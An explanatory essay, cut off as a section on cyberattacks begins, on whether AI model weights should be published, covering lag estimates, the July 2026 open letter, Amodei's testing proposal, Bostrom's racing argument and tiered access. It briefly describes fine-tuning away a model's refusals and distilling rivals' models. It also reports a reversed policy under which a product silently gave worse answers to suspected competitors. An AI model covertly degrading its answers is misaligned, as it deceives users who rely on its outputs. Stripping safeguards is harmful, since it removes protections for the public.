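# Open and closed AI: misuse, absorption by richer rivals, and the problem of shared safeguards

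## What open and closed mean, and the three ways open AI can fail

A trained AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone who has them can run it. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights, and closed if the developer keeps them and offers access only through an app or a paid interface.

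The choice matters because few organisations can afford to train such a model themselves. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research with advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies. Publishing the weights hands the result to everyone at once, to university laboratories and small firms as much as to rivals and criminals. In October 2023 a White House executive order asked for evidence on the benefits and risks, as CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, recounts. The dispute was still alive in the summer of 2026, when Washington debated a ban and decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). (Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for openness.)

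### What a developer can publish

Besides the weights, a developer can release the code that runs the finished model and the code that trained it. The developer can also release the training data, or at least an account of where it came from and how it was prepared, and documentation of how the model was designed and tested. An outsider who has only the weights can run the model and change it but cannot rebuild it from scratch, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*.

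Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale. Slightly shortened, and with newer examples where they exist, it runs as follows:

| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing directly | AI co-mathematician (Google DeepMind) |
| An app | Use the model inside that app | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| A paid programming interface | Build their own products on the model | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
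| The same, with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| The weights | Download, run and alter the model | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
| Weights, data and code | Rebuild the model as well | The national model of a Swiss public consortium |

The co-mathematician was still unreleased when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, listed it in May 2026.

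Only the last row is open source, though people often use the term for every downloadable model. An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to rebuild it. Such releases are rare. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none with the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software.

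Open models can still carry licence conditions. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro under two conditions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. A product with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Such terms probably work on large companies, which have something to lose in court. They do little to stop people who mean harm, because a developer can hardly enforce them once the weights are out, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence forbade military use, but people in China allegedly used its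 models for military purposes anyway.

Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes in the usual 16-bit format and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*. Even the compressed version is too large for an ordinary home computer. Most users of the largest open-weight models have to rent machines or use a company that hosts the model for them, which affects how much control anyone keeps.

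### What a closed developer can still do

A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, and every request passes through them. The developer can therefore monitor use and ban, say, an account that keeps asking for malware. If somebody finds a way past the model's safeguards, the developer can fix them for all users at once, and if the model proves too dangerous, the developer can withdraw it. Kapoor and colleagues rightly qualify this with "in theory", because a developer has to notice misuse before it can act.

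Publishing the weights ends all or nearly all of this. The developer does not see what people do with their own copies. It can release a fixed version but cannot make anyone install it, and products built on the old version inherit its flaws. It also cannot recall the copies people already have, which they can share with others.

Safeguards are measures against harmful use. Developers train some into the model, so that it refuses certain requests, and place others around it, such as filters on what users type and what the model produces. When a developer releases the weights, only the trained-in safeguards are included, and whoever runs a copy decides whether to add filters.

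Fine-tuning can also alter the trained-in kind. It means training an existing model further on new data to change what it does, and it needs far less computing power than the original training. Developers use it to adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but others can use it to train away the model's refusals. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only the other model's answers, not its weights, so a company can try it on a rival's closed model through the rival's paid interface.

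Most published weights reach the public through a model hub, a website where developers publish models and others download them. The central one is Hugging Face. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* cites the site's own count of over three million public models, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the Kimi weights were released there. A hub can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, though a determined one will look for a copy elsewhere.

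The distinction between open and closed models is not absolute. Companies that host open-weight models know which models their customers run, so a developer can sometimes arrange monitoring with a host, and users of the very largest models are more likely to rely on one. Customers allowed to fine-tune a closed model through its interface can also weaken its safeguards, and a closed developer loses exclusive control if someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues report no publicly confirmed theft of this kind up to December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

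### Who publishes open weights, and how far behind they are

At the end of 2026, the strongest open-weight model comes from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December, the top open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. The top American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323; its weights had come out two days earlier. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

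Other Chinese developers, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published leading models. In France, Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot's release, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Google and OpenAI have published the weights of their Gemma and gpt-oss models but keep their most capable models closed. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, citing CNBC, reports that Ergo is Amazon's first open-weight model and that Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron family.

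The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It is roughly the period when people can use a new ability only through a company that can monitor them. A long lag gives time to study the ability and prepare defences against misuse.

Epoch AI has published the best-known measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results on dozens of tests into one score for each model. For each day studied, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and Epoch averages the daily lags. Its earlier analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Between January and late May 2026, the average was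 four months, and the gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The estimated lag depends a good deal on what "significantly" means. The scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results, and it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. That test is lenient towards open models. If Epoch instead requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grows from four months to six.

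Epoch AI has not published a newer general figure. *Open-weight models*, its list of work on the subject as of late November 2026, adds only results for particular fields, such as a lag of six to seven months in cyber ability. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months using the research group METR's data on how long a task models can complete. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, since any model's lag grows daily until a better one replaces it. Ergo was 175 days behind at release.

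Raschka and Epoch measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in slightly different ways. Suppose a closed model scores 100 at the start of January, a better closed model appears at the start of June, and an open-weight model reaches 100 at the start of July. Epoch would call the open-weight model one month behind, because it counts from June, when a closed model first scored above 100. Raschka counts from January, when a closed model first reached 100, and would call the open-weight model six months behind.

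All these figures may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML test, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it acknowledges that some private testers may have used hosting companies that ran the open models badly. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, and the comparison leaves out any model that outsiders cannot test. Even so, by every estimate, an ability that appears in a closed model is available in a downloadable one within a year, and by most estimates within about six months.

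### Three failures, and how to measure misuse

Open development can fail through misuse. Anyone who can download a model can use it for fraud, hacking or worse, and its developer cannot stop them.

Open AI can also fail through absorption, when a richer company takes over an open project's results, staff, users or ownership. The company may build on the published work without publishing anything in return, or hire the people who did it. The project then closes or declines, and the public loses the alternative it was meant to provide.

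The third danger is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all contributed, but each gains by leaving it to others. Safeguards cost their developer money and may put off users, while everyone benefits from fewer disasters. When there are many independent developers, each is tempted to skimp on safeguards, and someone looking for an unguarded model needs to find only one who did.

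For misuse there is a standard way of framing the question, which comes from Kapoor and colleagues. They argue that the thing to assess is marginal risk: the harm a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. That a model can explain how to pick a lock counts for little if a web search explains it equally well. Their framework has six steps, which the proceedings *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) list. Applied to scam emails, they might go like this:

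1. Specify the threat: who would send the emails, to whom, and with what skill and money.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models, such as what people already lose to scams.
3. Assess the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters and bank checks.
4. Produce evidence of the marginal risk: do scammers with an open-weight model find more victims than scammers with the tools they had before?
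5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, for instance by improving the filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including how capable a model the analysis supposes.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They argued that the debate was so bitter because researchers had worked through different subsets of the steps. One might show that a model helped with something harmful, while another pointed out that the help was already available. Some of the 25 authors worked at organisations that publish open models, including Meta and EleutherAI, though the argument does not depend on this. Their assessment of the evidence dates from early 2024 and concerns much weaker models, so it has become more outdated than their method.

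*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that the framework gives steps but no exact criteria, so two people can follow it faithfully and still disagree about how much added risk is too much. The framework also deals only with intentional misuse and does not address absorption. Bengio and colleagues raise the more serious objection that each release becomes part of what people can already do, so the next one only has to look acceptable by comparison. A long series of releases could pass, each adding a little risk, while the total risk grew substantially.

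## The case for releasing weights freely

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, the forerunner of K3.1 Pro, and said it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The news rattled investors, and policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, as Shepard reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of building the model by distilling an American one. On 22 July more than 200 startups, writing as the Little Tech Association, sent the government a letter opposing a ban. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports their argument that cutting off foreign models could weaken American startups and create a monopoly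 among the AI giants.

Two days later, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft led the effort, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. The original signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI, which mostly offer closed models, signed over the following weekend, as Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026). Microsoft's later copy also lists Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign and published a reply three days after the letter.

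Many signatories stand to profit from open weights, as Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Nvidia sells chips to people who train and run models, and Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it sells access to closed models.

### The letter's arguments

The signatories first argue that releasing weights widens access. A startup or a university can build on a published model without training its own or paying for a leading closed model for every task. A hospital, for instance, could use a small, cheap model to sort appointment requests and pay for a top one only for hard problems.

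Supporters of open weights argue that they also increase competition. Only the developer and its chosen partners can sell access to a closed model, but any company with enough computers can offer a published one if the licence allows it. Hosting companies, chip makers and app developers then compete as well, which should push prices down.

Advocates of releasing weights also argue that it gives customers more control. A firm that builds its work around a closed service may find it hard to leave, and may lose what it has built if it does. If it has the weights, the firm can keep its data, adapt the model to its own needs and go on using the result.

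The last argument is about security. Attackers already use advanced AI, the signatories write, so defenders need comparable models to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond. Closed models can also be misused, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. If most of society relies on a handful of them, a break-in or hidden flaw at one company affects everyone who depends on its model.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control of the weights on release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should aim protections at demonstrated harms and avoid "premature restrictions". They also ask for public spending on computing power for researchers and startups, and defend distillation as an ordinary technique. They do not say what should happen once a downloadable model is good enough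 at hacking to be dangerous, which the industry expects within a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

The letter is short, and other supporters fill in steps that it skips. With those steps included, the argument runs like this:

1. People, firms and governments will come to depend on AI much as they depend on electricity or the internet.
2. Only a few companies can afford to train the best models.
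3. If those companies keep the weights, they decide who else may use the technology, at what price and for what purposes.
4. Outsiders cannot properly check the models without the weights.
5. Publishing the weights gives others a way around these companies, while an American ban would protect the companies' position and leave foreign developers free to publish.
6. Society can manage most of the risks of publication by other means.
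7. Developers should therefore be free to publish, and a government that wants to stop them should first have good evidence that the model in question is too dangerous.

### Who would control the technology

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, made the argument about power in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He compares AI to railways, oil and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy and who gained from it. He puts the full cost of training a new leading model in the billions of dollars. Universities did much of the research behind these models but have little access to the best ones. A few companies therefore decide who can work on the most advanced AI, which lines of research are allowed and how much of the technology everyone else can see.

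Konwinski's example is a policy Anthropic had recently introduced, which allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing system. Researchers protested that the company was changing the model's behaviour without telling anyone, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski objects to the company's belief that the decision was its own to make, so his objection would stand even if the policy had been a good one.

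A company that runs a closed service can raise prices, restrict uses, monitor its customers or withdraw access, as Truthout points out. It can also keep the model's flaws from the public, and it chooses the values it trains into the model. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out that the developers of open systems keep much of this power too, since they decide what to release and what values to build in. Releasing the weights does not give the public a say in how a model is made, but it lets people retrain their copies, and a copy they have downloaded keeps working whatever the developer later decides.

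Outside the United States, the company in control is usually foreign and answers to a foreign government. With open weights, no government could switch off another country's AI overnight, according to the Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model for a similar reason. It wanted to own the adapted version and did not want to pay for a system it could not see inside, according to the foreword to a February 2026 paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. Elizabeth Seger, who works at the same institute, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October article in MIT Technology Review. She also thinks of the technology as a public good.

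Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs". He proposes a well-funded research commons where scientists could work on the most advanced AI without joining a private company. His premises support wide access for researchers more directly than they support putting every model on the internet.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, goes further. It criticises a compromise that had become common, in which companies publish older or weaker models and keep their best ones closed. It argues that if useful work comes to require the best models, small businesses and public agencies will have to rent them from a few firms, which it calls "digital feudalism". On this view, open models can free people from dependence on those firms only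 if they are about as capable as the closed ones.

### Why outside inspection needs the weights

Most outside checks of leading models have relied on black-box access, in which the auditor sends the model questions and reads the answers. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain that an auditor who has the weights can mount stronger attacks on the model's safeguards and study the calculations inside it. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see what it does after someone has altered it, which matters because criminals would alter it too.

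*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) identifies three obstacles to research on closed models, the first of which is that the model may change. It cites a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, on which results differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since retired both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Downloaded weights stay the same, so researchers can repeat an experiment for as long as someone keeps a copy.

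Another obstacle is that a closed product contains more than a model. The company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If the product gets a sum right, a researcher cannot tell whether the model or the calculator did the arithmetic. With the weights, the researcher can run the model without these additions.

Fully closed products also hide the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word as it writes, showing only the finished text. Those probabilities help researchers estimate how confident the model is in, say, a medical diagnosis. Researchers can ask the model how sure it is, but its answer may not match the probabilities.

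Closed models are good enough for some purposes. For example, one successful attempt is enough to prove that a model can do a task at all. But a researcher cannot trace a behaviour to the inner workings of a closed model, because that requires the weights and may also require the training data or code.

None of this proves that everyone must have the weights, because a developer could give them to selected auditors under secure conditions. Casper and colleagues discuss ways to do so with little security risk. Supporters of publication can reply that the developer would then choose its inspectors and set the terms. Konwinski compares AI with medicine and aviation, which became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

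### Liberty and the burden of proof

Lambert (2026) told students at Harvard in *Open Language Models* that the case draws on two older traditions. The free-software movement of the 1980s held that people have a right to control their own computing. The open-source movement of the late 1990s made the practical claim that openness is a better way to build software. Most of the July letter belongs to the practical tradition. The ethical tradition survives in the idea that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property. Astral Codex Ten puts this idea forward but stays neutral on the policy question.

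In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, argued that the greater danger at present is the harm to innovation and freedom if the government favours one way of building AI over another. It worries that top-down control could let the government interfere with access to information or services, presumably because officials can pressure a few companies more easily than they can pressure thousands of people running their own copies. Open weights limit both the power of companies, which is Konwinski's main fear, and the power of the state, which is Cato's. Cato adds that people want different things from a model's answers, and that open models give them more choice.

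In *Open vs. Closed*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) asks whether language models will be a centralised technology like nuclear power or a more democratic one like solar power. He thinks the answer will depend partly on whether people can practically run them on local machines.

If liberty is the starting point, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a restriction. The AI Frontiers commentary gives the most careful version of this rule: governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Those measures need not involve the model. For example, banks can block fraudulent payments, software companies can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers can control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. The commentary would also accept requiring leading developers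 to get outside tests before release and share the findings. In August 2025 it judged that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but models have become much more capable since then. The rule could still be right if that judgement no longer holds, though it might then permit fewer releases.

Supporters also doubt that restrictions would achieve much. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, explains why Mozilla, where he is chief technology officer, signed the letter. He argues that a closed developer can cut off its own customers but not people who use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, companies that are mostly beyond Washington's reach. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules against open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave other countries to lead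 in open ones.

### Which claims depend on disputed facts

Some of these benefits don't depend on how capable the model is. Someone who runs a model on their own machines does not have to send private data to its developer, whereas a customer of a closed service has to trust the developer's promises about that data. The researcher Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that firms often wrongly fear that using an open model will make their data public. The privacy benefit is smaller for the largest models, since a firm that pays a hosting company to run one has to trust that company.

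Lower prices are another such benefit. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which signed the letter, cites research suggesting that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70 per cent and saved customers $25 billion. Nagle cautions that switching costs money at first, even if it is cheaper in the long run.

When weights are released, scientists can study a weak model as freely as a strong one, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt either one for their own use.

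Harmless and dangerous models both bring these benefits, so the benefits alone cannot determine which models a developer should publish. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, although some of them work at Z.ai, an open-weight developer. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. For more capable models, much of the case for release depends on the letter's claims about security.

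One argument for releasing weights freely is that open weights help defenders more than attackers. Supporters point to Hugging Face, which used an open model to investigate a break-in after closed ones refused to help. But attackers can download the same model, so the argument depends on which side uses it better and whether defenders could get equal help from closed models.

Another argument for releasing weights is that more people can look for a model's faults. Linux, the open-source operating system, has a large community of programmers who look for weaknesses and repair them. But a programmer who finds a bug in Linux can often point to the faulty lines and rewrite them. A model's weights contain no such lines, so outsiders may get better at finding its faults without getting much better at fixing them.

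*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists fewer single points of failure among the benefits of open weights. That should be true if people use many different models. But if most products build on the same few, as Tse and colleagues warn, a flaw in one model can make many products fail at once.

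## The case for testing models before their weights are released

Someone can accept nearly all the benefits that supporters of open weights describe and still think developers should test what a model can do before publishing its weights, and publish them only if the results are reassuring. For a small model that sorts hospital appointments, the test could be brief or unnecessary. A model that might help somebody make a virus could fail the test, and under this approach its weights should then stay private.

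### The argument from irreversibility

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous. If it holds back a model that turns out to be harmless, people go without it for a while, but the developer can still publish it later. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the "irreversibility dilemma" of open weights.

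In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous. Tests would take three months and catch a dangerous model four times out of five. If the model is harmless, each month of public use brings 1 unit of benefit. If it is dangerous, publishing it does 100 units of net harm.

Waiting costs 3 units if the model is harmless, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Testing prevents 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous and the tests catch it, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8. The developer should test first. Changing a single assumption can reverse the answer:

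| Assumption (illustrative) | Expected cost of waiting | Expected harm prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.7 | 8 | Test first |
| The developer can withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm | 2.7 | 0.8 | Publish now |
| The chance of danger is 2 per cent | 2.9 | 1.6 | Publish now |
| Three-quarters of the harm would happen anyway, through other models | 2.7 | 2 | Publish now |
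| Each month of public use brings 4 units of benefit | 10.8 | 8 | Publish now |

A developer cannot withdraw open weights once it has released them, so it has to learn about any danger beforehand. A closed developer can more or less publish at once, watch for trouble, and withdraw the model if it finds any. Even with open weights, testing is worth the wait only if the chance of danger is above about 3.6 per cent.

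The example also assumes that the tests can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. If they could not, waiting would only delay the same risk. The example leaves out false alarms too, which would deprive the public of the whole benefit of a harmless model instead of three months of it.

### When waiting holds up the wrong people

Delay does less good if the people it is meant to stop can get a similar model elsewhere. A spy agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal weights or distil a closed model, while a volunteer who maintains free software probably can't. Commey (2026) models this problem mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* In the paper's illustrative baseline, capable attackers take a little over a year on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take about seventeen months. On those figures, 61 per cent of the capable attackers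 and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute after one year. Publishing the weights at that point would give new access to a larger share of the defenders than of the capable attackers.

Publishing the weights would also help opportunists, who would never have bothered to find a substitute. Nearly all the help they get from the model is new. Whether publication does more good than harm therefore depends on how many opportunists there are and how much damage they can do.

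Commey compares four policies: keeping the model permanently behind a controlled service, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing, publishing at once with safeguards, and publishing at once with minimal safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing at once with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent, the head start in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and minimal safeguards in 7 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and the share for permanent control varied between 8 and 32 per cent when Commey narrowed or widened the range of assumptions.

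A head start helps only if defenders act on it in time. If they need two years on average to put protections in place, while attackers find a substitute in three months, a one-year head start has only an 11 per cent chance of working, and a longer one would hardly do better.

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for testing in the company's 27 July 2026 reply to the open letter. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

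His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. This fear doesn't depend on open weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret for its army. In response, he proposes keeping advanced chips out of China and cracking down on large-scale distillation.

Open weights matter more to his other fear, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will not behave as their developers intend. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory tests for these dangers before release. He speaks approvingly of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Testing should show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk.

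Amodei accepts the letter's points about access, control and, for some uses, competition, but he disputes its claims about security. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if all went well. He presents this as a worry that tests should check.

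The statement leaves open who would run the tests and what result would stop a release. Anthropic has proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A regulator with the power to refuse approval would in effect ban particular models, though not open weights as a category.

Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, because preventing biological weapons is in China's interest too. Without a global agreement, tests would delay some developers while others released comparable models, and the delays would prevent much less harm.

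### Bostrom on openness and racing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had examined the question a decade earlier, when OpenAI was new and openness was part of its brand. Bostrom (2016) used "openness" in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* mostly to mean publishing code and research promptly, but much of his reasoning also applies to downloadable weights, which were not yet the issue.

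He thought almost any kind of openness was desirable in the near term because it spreads useful technology. His doubts were about the period when developers come close to building AI that far surpasses humans. Even then, he favored sharing safety techniques and risk analyses, provided this did not give away too much else. He also welcomed openness about a project's goals, values and governance, which could build trust between rivals. He thought openness about what a system can do had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also intensify a race. He was most doubtful about sharing the science and the source code.

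If everyone has the same methods, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them end up close to the front. If making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished, a developer two years ahead can do that work and keep its lead, but one only a month ahead would lose it, perhaps to a less careful rival. A developer with a small lead could also lose it if the safe version is slower or less capable than the unsafe one. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards.

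Bostrom also gave weight to the arguments for openness. Openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. Outsiders may also judge safety better than insiders, who can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. In the version published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017, Bostrom recommended partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He thought someone who cares mainly about people alive today might weigh openness differently, since those people have more to gain from faster progress.

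Bostrom considered whether a project could publish freely at first and close later, when the danger is greater. He saw that this would weaken one of the main reasons for openness, because nobody can rely on a developer's promise to share the benefits if it can stop sharing whenever it likes. He also remarked in a footnote that closed projects may find it easier to open up than open ones to close. If so, a project that starts open gives up a choice it would have kept by starting closed. This is the argument from irreversibility applied to a whole research programme.

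### Between full release and none

Staged release lets developers learn about a model before they commit to releasing it fully. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended auditing models during a staged release and letting a neutral board choose who gets early access. A developer that chooses its own testers may be accused of favouritism, and testers may hold back criticism for fear of losing access. Developers of open models sometimes delay release too, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

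Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose a system of tiers for access to models. Most models could remain openly available. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as researchers must apply for access to the medical records in UK Biobank. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a protected environment that doesn't give them the weights. Developers should not release a model at all if they cannot do so safely.

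The tiers need agreed thresholds, which did not exist when Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Two months earlier, Anthropic had applied extra protections to its closed Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated the same month, did better than Opus 4 on general tests of ability. Such tests do not measure danger directly, but the contrast shows that one company's caution may achieve little. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds and tests. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

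In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Asawa and Gonzalez focus on who should understand the most advanced models. They reject a choice between unrestricted weights and trust in a few companies. They argue that weaker open models would avoid the safety problem without changing who holds power, and that existing outside evaluations don't go far enough because the companies set the terms. They propose well-funded non-profit institutions that would do advanced research, train independent experts and give trusted researchers secure access to the inner workings of models. The proposal is close to the research commons that Konwinski wants, and they thank him for comments on their drafts.

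These authors all reject both a general ban on open weights and the release of every model, but they would not always reach the same decision. Özcan and colleagues put the burden on the developer to show that release is safe. Amodei wants the decision to rest on test results, with no presumption against open weights. Asawa and Gonzalez offer no rule for deciding whether to release a particular model. Even a perfect test would not resolve Bostrom's worry about racing, because a model that is harmless in itself can still help rivals catch up.

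They also disagree about how far openness limits the power of large companies. For Asawa and Gonzalez, concentrated power is as serious a problem as unsafe models. Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power but thinks open models only partly help, since people still need expensive computers to train and run them, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

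### The charge of self-interest

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that closed companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open-weight models. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, or using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Kahn reports Sacks's prediction that an AI regulator would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China.

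Less hostile critics share part of the suspicion. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, said it was suspicious that American companies were calling for slower development just as cheaper Chinese models undercut them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both still think the companies' safety concerns are sincere.

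Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic proposes are meant to slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, with exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's abilities. He also opposed the ban that would have shielded his company from Chinese competition. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* adds that his warnings about his own models helped bring about an American ban. Axios gives a less flattering account, in which officials imposed export controls after Anthropic disputed how serious a security flaw was. The controls took its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

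The reply is only partly convincing. Exemptions protect startups and universities, but not a company like Moonshot that publishes models close to the best closed ones. If a closed developer's model does badly in a test, the developer can put more safeguards around it and try again, but an open developer cannot rely on those safeguards once the weights are public, so the same result may prevent the release. Applying the same tests to both could therefore still favour closed companies, even if the danger was real.

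But the case for testing does not depend on Anthropic's motives. Bostrom made his argument before the company existed. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called for mandatory tests the week before Amodei's statement. Many of the letter's signatories also have money at stake. The conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone other than AI companies write and mark the tests, rather than to do without them.

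## Cyberattacks: do attackers or defenders gain more from open models?

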